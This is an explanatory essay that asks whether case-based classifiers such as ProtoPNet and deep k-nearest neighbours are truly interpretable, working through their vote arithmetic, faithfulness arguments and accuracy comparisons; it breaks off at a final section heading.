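# Do Case-Based Classifiers Deserve to Be Called Inherently Interpretable?

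## What is a case-based classifier, and what does "inherently interpretable" mean?

A case-based classifier is a machine-learning model that labels a new input by comparing it with stored examples, or parts of them, and combining the results. One well-known example, the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet), identifies the species of a bird in a photograph. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained it on photographs of 200 species and traced its prediction for a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The model matched the bird's head to a stored patch from a training photograph of that species, with a similarity score of 6.499, and its wing to another stored patch, with a score of 4.392. It weighted and added such scores for every species, and the red-bellied woodpecker had the highest total. A user who wants to know why the model chose that species can look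 at the patches and their scores.

Chen and colleagues call this a "transparent reasoning process", and they stress that the model uses the patches it displays to make the classification. The user can therefore see which cases counted and by how much, but not why the two heads counted as similar. A neural network turned both patches into lists of numbers before they were compared, and nobody can interpret those numbers. The score might rest on the red crown or on something in the background. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, describe a simpler case in which a person who sees two red, round objects may suppose that the model matched them by colour when it relied on shape. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of models that work with parts of images, lists the gap between computed similarity and human judgements of similarity among the field's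 unresolved problems. Advocates nonetheless call such models "inherently interpretable", meaning that people can understand how the model itself works and need no second model to explain it.

### The parts of the model

The first part of the classifier is a neural network called the encoder, written φ. It takes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a list of numbers φ(x), called the embedding of x. The latent space is the set of all possible embeddings. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes that prototype models often use a pre-trained black-box network as the encoder. Chen and colleagues, for example, started with standard image networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

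The model then measures how far apart two embeddings lie. The usual measure is the Euclidean distance: subtract one list from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. In symbols,

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

A short distance means high similarity. Because φ is learned during training, researchers call the similarity learned too. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that learning a distance measure directly is mathematically equivalent to learning an encoder and then applying the ordinary Euclidean distance to its outputs. Training the encoder therefore determines which cases count as similar.

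Case-based classifiers differ in what they store. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps the whole training set, finds the k stored examples closest to the input (its neighbours) and assigns the most common label among them. Rudin and colleagues trace the method to 1951 work by Fix and Hodges, and in its original form it needs no training. A prototype classifier keeps a smaller set of reference vectors, called prototypes, and compares every input with each of them. This saves time and avoids relying on neighbours that may be poor representatives of their class. In ProtoPNet, each prototype corresponds to a patch of one training image, so the head and wing of a bird in the input can match patches from different photographs.

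*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the last step, the vote, with a toy model that uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins. For one image, the five similarity scores are 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2. The weights for "emperor" are 10, 10, 7, 0 and 0, and those for "royal" are 0, 0, 5, 10 and 15. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the model outputs "royal penguin". Soria and colleagues call the prototype that scored 8 "royal beak", but they note that such names are only there to help the reader, since training neither uses nor produces them.

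Case-based classification does not require a neural network. Suppose a hospital stores two numbers for each past patient, age and systolic blood pressure. A new patient aged 64 with a pressure of 150 is close to a stored patient aged 61 with a pressure of 146. They differ by three years and four units of pressure, which gives a distance of 5. A doctor can check that comparison and dispute it, perhaps because three years of age should weigh less or because kidney function should also count. The two numbers go straight into the distance formula, without being transformed by an encoder. ProtoPNet does a similar subtraction over 128, 256 or 512 numbers for each patch, depending on the version, but none of those numbers has a name, so an ornithologist who thinks a similarity score is too high cannot identify a particular number to dispute.

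### Post-hoc explanation, faithfulness and plausibility

A post-hoc explanation of a model comes from a separate method applied after training. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), it is most often a second model that developers build to explain the first.

Similar cases can appear in a post-hoc explanation too. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, lists "explanation by example" among the post-hoc methods. A developer trains an ordinary neural network, then uses a separate search to find the k training examples whose hidden-layer representations are closest to the input's. The user sees those examples next to the prediction, and the display could look exactly like a case-based classifier's. But in the procedure Lipton describes, deleting the neighbours would not change the label, because they play no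 part in the prediction, whereas deleting a case-based classifier's stored cases can change the label, because those cases vote on it.

This difference bears on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what the model computed. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) illustrate the distinction with a classifier that has an added component for writing justifications, trained on explanations that people wrote. Its justifications will tend to sound right because it was trained to imitate human explanations, but nothing guarantees that they describe the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who mistakes such a justification for the model's real reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend. In that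 case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

They also conclude that human ratings cannot establish faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so ratings measure only plausibility. This matters for bird patches because two woodpecker heads side by side are very persuasive, and would be just as persuasive if the score had come from the tree trunk behind them.

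For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that must be verified with the same tests that apply to post-hoc methods. They cite the precedent of attention, a mechanism in language networks that assigns a weight to each word of the input. Several researchers had regarded those weights as inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will prove strictly faithful, and they would rather measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and inputs. Faithfulness remains hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a field that relies on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

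### What makes a model interpretable

No formal definition of interpretability commands general agreement. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) blames the research community for failing to settle on one, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still treats the matter as open. The definition that advocates of case-based classifiers use comes from Rudin, who wrote in 2018 that interpretability depends on the domain and that no all-purpose definition can exist. In the version that Rudin and colleagues published in 2021, an interpretable model is one that obeys a set of constraints, specific to its domain, which make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. They also write it as an optimisation problem. Among the permitted models f, choose the one that minimises

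(average error of f on the training data) + C × (interpretability penalty of f)

subject to whatever hard constraints the domain calls for. The constant C sets how much accuracy a developer will trade for a lower penalty. For a table of medical measurements the penalty might count the variables in use, since people can only keep a handful in mind. Counting pixels would be pointless for photographs, and there Rudin and colleagues recommend other constraints, with case-based reasoning among them.

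ProtoPNet meets this definition almost automatically. The definition is also generous, because it requires only that the model or its predictions become easier to understand than they would otherwise be. A classifier can therefore qualify through clearer predictions even if the model stays obscure.

Rudin and colleagues distinguish between fully and partially interpretable models. People can understand all the calculations in a fully interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with few terms. In a partially interpretable model, they can follow only some of the calculations, or can understand the predictions without understanding the model. Rudin and colleagues prefer full interpretability for most problems with tabular data. For images, they separate extracting features from making the prediction, and they concede that a person "may not be able to understand the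 full mapping" from image to features. The person may still be able to check by eye that the model has picked up a recognisable feature, and can then follow the final sum. By that description, a case-based image classifier with a neural encoder is only partially interpretable, which the label "inherently interpretable" does not make clear.

Lipton approached the question from the other end and asked what people could mean by calling a model transparent. He found three senses:

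- **Simulatability** concerns the whole model. A person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
- **Decomposability** concerns the parts. Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a branch of a decision tree reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Models that run on anonymous or heavily engineered features fail.
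- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns training. For a linear model one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, and for deep networks no comparable guarantee exists.

Later authors have kept Lipton's three terms but changed the meaning of the last. Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to describe how a model was produced. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure that leads from input to output, and says that nearest-neighbour models have it because finding the most similar stored point and copying its label is a clear procedure. A case-based classifier with a neural encoder can therefore be algorithmically transparent in one sense but not the other.

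| What the label could mean | Neighbours on a few readable features | Prototypes on embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| A person can work through the whole calculation | Yes, while k and the number of features stay small | No, the encoder has millions of parameters |
| Every part has a plain meaning | Yes | The vote does, the numbers in the embedding do not |
| Training comes with guarantees (Lipton) | Yes, there is nothing to train | Not for the encoder |
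| The procedure from input to output is clear | Yes | In outline: encode, compare, weight, add |
| The model obeys constraints that aid understanding (Rudin) | Yes | Yes |

Even the middle column holds only under certain conditions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, observes that a person can't simulate a nearest-neighbour model when k is very high, and that complex features or distance functions make the model hard to take apart. Only the algorithm's operations then remain transparent. An encoder with dozens of layers is a very complex distance function, so the same reasoning applies to case-based classifiers that compare embeddings.

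Some recent definitions are stricter. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires, among other things, that the variables in an explanation take part in computing the output, and that the explanation predict, within a fixed tolerance, how far the output will move when someone intervenes on the model. Explanations from case-based classifiers easily meet the first requirement but can fail the second, as the toy penguins show. ProtoPNet shows the user the few prototypes with the highest scores. If it shows only one, the explanation for the first image is "royal beak, 8". Soria and colleagues then consider another image, with scores of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The beak took part in both votes, and the explanation is the same because the top prototype and its score are unchanged. But the totals are now 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the label flips. Showing all five scores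 with their weights would fix this problem, but it would not make the scores themselves readable.

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) goes further and requires a model's variables to match human concepts, so that "red" in the model corresponds to what people call red. The individual numbers in an embedding have no obvious meaning of this kind. A prototype might still meet the requirement if it responded to woodpecker heads, and only to them, across many photographs. This has to be tested by experiment, because the model's design cannot guarantee it.

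## How does the model get from stored cases to a prediction?

Case-based classifiers with a neural encoder differ in how they count votes and in whether the encoder was trained for the vote. Deep k-nearest neighbours adds a vote among whole training examples to an already trained network. The deep weighted averaging classifier also compares whole examples, but its encoder is trained for the vote. ProtoPNet stores image patches and learns which ones to store.

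### Deep k-nearest neighbours

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) starts with a network already trained in the standard way. Each layer of the network turns the numbers from the layer below into new numbers, so every layer has its own embedding of the input. Early layers tend to respond to shapes and colours, and later ones to whole objects. Two photographs can therefore be close together in one layer and far apart in another.

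The method looks for neighbours in all of the layers:

1. Run every training example through the network and store each layer's output, along with the example's label.
2. Run the new input through the network. At each layer, find the k stored examples with the highest cosine similarity to it, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75.
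3. For each possible label, count the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. This count is the label's nonconformity.
4. Compute the same count for a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that played no part in training. Papernot and McDaniel set aside 750 or 850 of them, depending on the dataset. The p-value of a possible label is the share of calibration examples whose nonconformity is at least as high.
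5. Predict the label with the highest p-value.

Suppose a network has three layers and k is 5, so that 15 neighbours vote on whether a photograph shows a panda or a school bus. Three neighbours are pandas in the first layer, four in the second and all five in the third. "Panda" then has a nonconformity of 3 and "school bus" has 12. If 40 of 100 calibration examples have a nonconformity of 3 or more, and two have 12 or more, the p-values are 0.40 and 0.02, and the model predicts "panda".

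The p-values also provide two measures of how far to trust the answer. Confidence is 1 minus the second-highest p-value (0.98 here), and it is high when no other label has much support. Credibility is the highest p-value (0.40 here), and it is low when even the winning label has little support in the training data. Papernot and McDaniel tested credibility on rotated or otherwise transformed images and on images from classes missing from the training data. Average credibility was below 10%, whereas the original network gave its answers a probability of 20% to 50%.

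A reader who has the neighbours' labels and the calibration counts can check steps 3 to 5 by hand. This is tedious, because even a three-layer network would have 225 neighbours at k = 75. All neighbours count equally, so the closest training example has no more influence than the 75th. Similarity only determines which examples are counted, and the encoder determines similarity. Step 2 is hardly possible to check by hand, because the first layers in these experiments produce tens of thousands of numbers per image.

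In Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours algorithm, the neighbours' labels determine the prediction. Later descriptions sometimes give the neighbours a smaller role. The survey *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the method as a way to audit a prediction. If the network's usual output supplies the label and the neighbours are used only to audit it, they are a post-hoc explanation.

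### The deep weighted averaging classifier

An ordinary neural classifier ends with a layer that computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities, using a formula called softmax. Once training is over, the model no longer needs the training examples. Card, Zhang and Smith (2018), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, remove the softmax and compute the probabilities from the training examples themselves:

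P(class c | x) = (sum of the weights of stored examples in class c) / (sum of the weights of all stored examples)

The weight of a stored example is exp(−d²), where d is the Euclidean distance between its embedding and the input's. The weight is 1 when the embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Card and colleagues took the formula from Nadaraya–Watson regression, an older statistical method. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) compares classifiers of this kind to an election in which each training example votes for its own label and closer examples' votes count more.

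Here is a vote with four stored examples:

| Stored example | Class | Squared distance d² | Weight exp(−d²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.1 | 0.905 |
| 2 | B | 0.2 | 0.819 |
| 3 | A | 0.3 | 0.741 |
| 4 | B | 1.0 | 0.368 |

The weights add up to 1.646 for class A and 1.187 for class B. The probability of A is 1.646 / (1.646 + 1.187), or about 0.58, so the model predicts A. An unweighted count would have been a tie. Deleting example 1 reduces the probability of A to about 0.38 and changes the prediction to B, which confirms that the example contributed to the result.

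A reader can check every column to the right of "squared distance" with a calculator, but the distances themselves come from the encoder. Card and colleagues acknowledge that, although their model shows how much weight each training example received, it remains difficult to explain why.

The probability can also mislead. If the input were much less like the stored cases, and each squared distance in the table were larger by 10, every weight would shrink by the same factor, about 22,000, and the probability of A would still be 0.58. Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) object in *SIC* that this kind of model always presents at least one stored example as similar, whatever the input. Card and colleagues likewise found that their classifier gave fairly high probabilities to inputs unlike its training data.

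Card and colleagues address this by computing credibility from the sum of weights before dividing. In the example, the sum for class A falls from 1.646 to about 0.00007 because no stored case is close. Distances in the latent space have no absolute meaning, so they compare the sum with those of a calibration set, much as Papernot and McDaniel do with their counts. Card and colleagues also show the weights to the user. In one of their examples, the model correctly labels a picture of wide-legged trousers and the nearest training images look similar, but the weights are low because most trousers in the dataset have narrow legs. They take the low weights as a reason to be sceptical of the prediction.

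Training uses the same kind of vote as prediction. The developer draws a small random batch of training examples, has the model predict each one's label from the others in the batch, and adjusts the encoder to reduce the errors. This moves examples with the same label closer together. The encoder can use any feature that helps it do so, including features that a person would consider irrelevant. Deep k-nearest neighbours differs in that its network was not trained to produce good neighbours. In both cases, though, the training objective rewards correct labels and doesn't account for what people find similar.

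After training, every stored example votes. A complete explanation would therefore list the weights of the whole training set, which can contain tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. Users will see only the closest few, so Card and colleagues measured how often the k closest examples alone would have produced the same label as the full vote:

| Dataset | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
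| Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Stack Overflow (titles of programming questions) | 81% | 85% | 89% |
| Covertype (a table of data with seven classes) | 76% | 77% | 83% |

On the first two datasets, a handful of neighbours nearly always shows which label wins the vote. On Covertype, a user who looked at 100 neighbours would still see the wrong winner for about one input in six. Even when the neighbours examined favour the winning label, the remaining examples may still have mattered. Card and colleagues report that, for most test inputs, a substantial proportion of the training set must be counted before the remaining weights are too small to overturn the label. A list short enough for people to read therefore only approximates the vote, which the full list of weights describes exactly.

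### How ProtoPNet scores an image

ProtoPNet's encoder turns a 224-by-224-pixel bird photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of cells, each with its own embedding. The model stores ten prototypes for each of the 200 species, or 2,000 in all. Each prototype is a list of numbers as long as a cell's embedding, so the model can compute the distance between any prototype and any cell.

Chen and colleagues convert each squared distance into a similarity score:

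s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The constant ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If ε = 0.0001 and d² = 0.01, the fraction is 1.01 / 0.0101 = 100, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 4.6. A perfect match would score about 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 would score 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 would score 0.7. The score is therefore very sensitive to small differences between close matches. In an embedding of 128 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1, a squared distance of 0.01 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.009 per number, and removing that difference would double the score.

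Each prototype now has 49 scores, one per cell, and the model keeps only the highest. So a prototype of a red head contributes the same amount whether the matching cell is at the top or the bottom of the photograph, and a second matching cell adds nothing. These scores then go into the weighted vote.

For the red-bellied woodpecker from the previous section, Chen and colleagues print three of the rows for the correct species:

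| Prototype | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Third prototype | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |

The species' total is 32.736. The runner-up in the illustration, the red-cockaded woodpecker, has a total of 16.886, and its best prototype scores only 2.452.

A reader can check each multiplication, but the three rows add up to only 16.929 points, slightly more than half of the total. The rest comes from prototypes that the illustration omits. To check the whole total, a reader would need a list of all the scores and weights, which the model can supply.

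A reader can also calculate the distances from the scores. If ε was 0.0001, the squared distance is about 0.0014 for the head and about 0.012 for the wing, which is almost nine times as large. To trace the prediction back further, the reader needs the embeddings, which come from the encoder.

### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Training has three stages, and developers can repeat the cycle.

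**Learning the latent space.** In the first stage, the developer trains the encoder and the prototypes together. The vote weights stay fixed. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. Training minimises

classification error + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the two extra terms. To compute the cluster cost, find the smallest squared distance between any cell of a training image and any prototype of the correct species, then average over all the images. A low cost means that each image has at least one cell close to one of its own species' prototypes. The separation cost does the same calculation with the prototypes of the wrong species and puts a minus sign in front, so that minimising it pushes those prototypes away.

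The only human judgements in this process are the species labels. Nobody marks heads or wings, and no term in the training objective rewards the model for matching parts that a person would match. Chen and colleagues expect meaningful clusters to form because parts characteristic of one species help to tell it from the others. When they examined the images closest to three prototypes, they found albatross heads, yellow wing stripes on warblers and gull feet. That is encouraging evidence about those three prototypes, but training did not require them to match recognisable parts.

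**Projection.** After the first stage, a prototype is a point in the latent space that may not correspond to any image. An earlier prototype network used a decoder, a second network that turns embeddings back into pictures, but according to Chen and colleagues it could not produce realistic pictures when trained on natural images. ProtoPNet avoids the problem by replacing each prototype with the closest cell embedding from any training image of the same species. Each prototype is then identical to the embedding of a real training patch, so when the model displays a patch as a prototype's source, the numbers in the comparison did come from that training image. Marking the corresponding area on the photograph is a separate step with its own problems.

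In the last stage, the developer holds the encoder and prototypes fixed and adjusts only the vote weights. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and species other than its own towards zero. Without it, the model could rely heavily on negative reasoning, in which a bird gains points for one species by failing to look like another. Chen and colleagues prefer a model that gathers positive evidence, which is also easier to follow. This stage is a convex optimisation problem, so any minimum the optimiser finds is as good as any other, which is not guaranteed when training the encoder.

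### What the projection theorem guarantees

Moving a prototype changes its distance to every cell, so projection could change the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it does not. Their theorem applies to one image at a time, and only to images that the model classified correctly before projection. It assumes that:

- For each prototype, the closest cell in the image is the same before and after projection.
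- No prototype moves far compared with its original distance from that cell. The limits depend on a number δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.5, a prototype of the correct class can move by at most 22% of that distance, and one of a wrong class by slightly less than 18%. The correct class's prototypes must also start within a distance of about 0.71 from their closest cells.
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m′.
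- Each prototype has a vote weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class.

Under these conditions, projection lowers the correct class's total by at most

Δ = m′ × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and raises any other class's total by at most the same amount. If the correct class was ahead by at least 2Δ, it still wins.

The required lead is large. With ten prototypes per class and δ = 0.5, Δ is about 8.1, so the correct class must lead by 16.2 points. The lead must be at least 13.9 points for any permitted value of δ. The red-bellied woodpecker led the red-cockaded woodpecker by 15.85 points, but in the finished model, whose weights differ from those in the theorem. The last condition is also false when projection first takes place, because the weights for other species are still −0.5 and only approach zero in the next stage.

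The theorem is best read as explaining why projection should do little harm when prototypes already lie close to real patches. It does not prove that a particular trained model keeps all its predictions. A developer can check this by running the model on the same images before and after projection and counting the predicted labels that change.

The theorem's conditions concern only distances, weights and numbers of prototypes, so it doesn't establish whether the patches mean anything to a person. A prototype that corresponds to a patch of branches or sky can satisfy the conditions as well as one that corresponds to a woodpecker's head. Chen and colleagues report that some prototypes do correspond to background. The training patches closest to such a prototype usually come from several species, so an automatic procedure can find and remove the prototype.

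### Recent descendants

Some recent classifiers still use a plain neighbour vote. *Retrieval-Based Cross-Domain Generalization in Optical Networks via Global Features* (2026) predicts the transmission quality of optical connections by encoding them in a latent space and taking a majority vote among the k most similar stored ones. The paper distinguishes this from a neighbour search on the raw measurements, because training has arranged the latent space according to the quality labels. *Masked Swingers* (2026) uses a weighted vote to compare image encoders. Each of the k nearest neighbours gets a weight of exp(s/T), where s is its cosine similarity and T is a constant tuned between 0.005 and 0.5, or beyond if the best value falls at the edge. The choice of T matters a great deal to anyone reading the neighbours as an explanation, because a neighbour whose similarity is higher by 0.01 gets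 about seven times the weight at T = 0.005 but only 2% more at T = 0.5.

Other descendants reduce the number of cases a person has to inspect. *GraphNNK* (2026), which classifies graphs such as networks of linked items, gives weight only to neighbours that add information the others lack, so near-duplicates drop out of the vote. Wolf and colleagues keep a few stored examples per class, which they choose by clustering the training embeddings and taking the training image closest to each cluster's centre. They add up the similarities for each class without dividing by the total, so an input that resembles none of the stored examples can receive low scores for every class. They also use a B-cos encoder, which lets them trace a score back to individual pixels.

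*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* compares ProtoPNet with two successors, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. ProtoPool lets several classes share a prototype. It also subtracts a prototype's average score across the image from its highest score, so a prototype that matches every part of the image equally scores zero. PIP-Net treats each channel of the encoder's output, which has one number per cell, as a map of where some part appears, instead of storing prototype vectors. It allows only positive vote weights.

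Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) simplify training further in *OPAL*. Before training, they assign each class its own set of axes in the latent space and call these axes prototypes. At each cell, the model divides a fixed amount of activation among the axes, then keeps each axis's highest activation across all cells. It predicts the class whose axes best match the resulting pattern. The prototypes never move, so the model needs only one training stage and no projection, the step that tied each ProtoPNet prototype to a real photograph. Without that step, OPAL can show which region of the input activated an axis, but it has no stored training patch to put beside it. Carretero and colleagues describe their model as prototype-based and interpretable by design, but a model that compares its input with fixed axes is not case-based in the usual sense.

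## Why do advocates say the explanation is faithful by design?

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, developers should replace black-box models instead of explaining them. Combined with what Chen and colleagues claim for ProtoPNet, the argument has five steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation is a different calculation from the model it explains, so it must sometimes be wrong.
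2. People who cannot tell when it is wrong cannot rely on it.
3. A case-based classifier shows the comparisons that it adds up to reach its prediction, so its explanation does not approximate anything.
4. A case-based classifier can be about as accurate as a black box.
5. Developers should therefore use the case-based classifier.

### Why post-hoc explanations fail

Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong" because a readable model that imitated the black box perfectly could replace it. As long as the black box is needed, the two must differ somewhere. An explanation model that agrees with the black box on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that users can trust neither model. Developers also have more to troubleshoot, since an odd result could come from either one.

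A developer can catch the 10% by running both models on the same input and discarding the explanation whenever their outputs differ. It is much harder to detect an explanation that gives the same output as the original model for a different reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model that approximated COMPAS and included race as a variable, then concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can closely match the outputs of one that does not, and comparing those outputs would not reveal the difference.

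Her argument rules out a readable model that fully reproduces an unreadable one. It does not show that every post-hoc explanation is false. For example, "The applicant's postcode is not an input to this model" can be true of a black box, although it leaves out almost everything the model does.

Saliency maps have a different weakness. They highlight the pixels that most affected a network's output but don't show how the network used them. Rudin prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. ProtoPNet also scores how closely parts of a photograph match its prototypes. For a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, Chen and colleagues report a similarity of 3.954 to a head prototype of that species and 1.447 to a head prototype of Brewer's sparrow. A saliency map might highlight the head for both species,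 but the scores show which species' prototype it matches more closely.

### Showing the cases that were used

Estate agents often price a house by looking at comparable sales. Suppose an agent finds three, at £300,000, £320,000 and £360,000, and gives them weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The estimate is the weighted average, £318,000. A seller who asks for an explanation can see the three sales and repeat the calculation.

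A second agent estimates £318,000 by instinct and then looks up the same three sales to show the seller, so the two agents' explanations look identical. If the third house had sold for £310,000 instead, the first agent's estimate would fall to £308,000, but the second agent's would stay at £318,000 because it was not based on the sales.

Chen and colleagues make the same point about patches that a developer finds by searching for what most strongly activates a filter in an ordinary image network. Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, these patches "do not participate in the actual model computation", so explanations based on them are not always faithful.

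The argument has supporters in medicine. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, describe post-hoc explanations as approximations that can be inconsistent or misleading, and they recommend prototype models as one of several alternatives. In their example, a model predicts intermediate risk for a patient because she resembles one earlier patient who survived a short time and another who survived longer. They prefer each prototype to be a real patient, so that a doctor can open that patient's record.

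Users may still disagree with the model. Rudin and colleagues say that interpretable models let people decide whether to trust them, and that people may decide not to. A seller who sees the comparable sales, for example, may conclude that the agent chose badly.

### Does accuracy suffer?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Her main evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful variables. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. Rudin and colleagues extend the claim to images, saying that many techniques gain substantial interpretability without sacrificing accuracy, and cite ProtoPNet as an example.

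ProtoPNet's own results are less favourable. Chen and colleagues trained six encoders on cropped bird photographs, once as ordinary networks and once as ProtoPNets:

| Encoder | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
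| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

The largest loss was 3.5 points, and ProtoPNet did better with the two weakest encoders. A developer who wanted the best single model would have lost 2.1 points by choosing ProtoPNet (80.2% against 82.3%).

Chen and colleagues recovered the loss by adding together the totals from three ProtoPNets, which raised accuracy to 84.8%. The combined model has 30 prototypes per species instead of 10, so readers have more to inspect, and a fair comparison would also combine three ordinary networks. On uncropped photographs, a combination of three ProtoPNets reached 80.8%, compared with 84.1% for the one model that Chen and colleagues list as having no interpretability and 86.5% for the best of the models that highlight parts of the image.

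More recent results are mixed. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, keep a trained encoder unchanged and replace only the layers after it with a prototype vote. Carretero and colleagues train the encoder together with OPAL's fixed axes. Both tested their models on the same collection of 200 bird species:

| Model | Encoder | Ordinary network | Prototype model | Difference (points) |
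|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 82.5% | −2.0 |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% | 87.6% | −0.8 |
| ProtoQuant | DeiT-Small | 86.9% | 86.9% | 0.0 |
| OPAL | ResNet-50 | 72.6% | 80.8% | +8.2 |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2% | 85.6% | +1.4 |

OPAL equalled or beat the ordinary network in 39 of 45 comparisons across five datasets, and its largest loss was one point. However, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 72.6% in one of the two papers and 84.5% in the other, probably because the training procedures differed. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, OPAL beat its own baseline but scored 2.8 points below the ordinary network that Janusz and colleagues trained. A weak baseline can therefore make a prototype model appear to improve accuracy.

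Comparisons with older models need similar care. Carretero and colleagues list ProtoPNet at 79.2%, five points below their ConvNeXt-Tiny baseline. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports the same 79.2% for ResNet-50, so the gap may be due largely to an older encoder.

ProtoQuant lost more accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, dropping from 80.85% to 77.86% with ResNet-50 and from 84.14% to 82.87% with ConvNeXt-Large. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, building truly interpretable models that match black boxes is still an unresolved problem.

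These newer figures are also only indirect evidence about case-based classifiers, because OPAL's axes are not stored cases and ProtoQuant's prototypes are learned vectors, which Janusz and colleagues illustrate with the nearest training patches. Overall, the results suggest that a prototype vote usually lowers accuracy by a few points at most, though they do not show that the loss is zero.

### What the vote guarantees

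The third step of the argument, that nothing is approximated, is correct for the vote. In ProtoPNet, the total for a species c is

total(c) = w(c,1) × s(1) + w(c,2) × s(2) + … + w(c,m) × s(m)

where s(1) to s(m) are the similarity scores and w(c,1) to w(c,m) are the weights for that species. Someone who has all the scores and weights can reproduce the total exactly, apart from rounding. A post-hoc model has to be checked for how often it agrees with the original, but here the explanation and the last step of the model are the same sum.

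The list also predicts what will happen if someone removes a case. In the earlier vote with four stored examples, the weights added up to 1.646 for class A and 1.187 for class B, giving A a probability of 0.58. If an A case with weight w is removed, the new probability is

P(A) = (1.646 − w) / (2.833 − w)

For a B case, only the bottom of the fraction changes. The results are:

| Case removed | Weight | New probability of A | Label |
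|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (class A) | 0.905 | 0.38 | B |
| 2 (class B) | 0.819 | 0.82 | A |
| 3 (class A) | 0.741 | 0.43 | B |
| 4 (class B) | 0.368 | 0.67 | A |

Removing either of A's two cases changes the label, because each has a weight larger than A's lead of 0.459. A user can work this out from the weights without running the model again. A user could not do this kind of calculation from the second estate agent's list of sales.

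But an ordinary image classifier typically ends with a weighted sum too, and a complete list of that layer's inputs and weights would reproduce its output just as exactly. Hardly anyone would call that list an explanation, because its entries are unnamed numbers. A case-based classifier attaches a training example to each entry. The guarantee applies only to the arithmetic, so the explanation's value depends on whether people can tell from the examples what the scores mean.

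This is why Jacovi and Goldberg's demand that developers verify claims of inherent interpretability still applies. The attention weights they discuss also take part in their network's computation, but that did not settle whether the weights were faithful explanations. Case-based classifiers have one advantage over attention, which is that after the vote they only choose the highest total or convert the totals into probabilities, whereas later layers can transform what attention weights produce. Developers can verify the vote by adding up the list, but they need other tests for any claim about what the scores measure.

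### Displays that leave cases out

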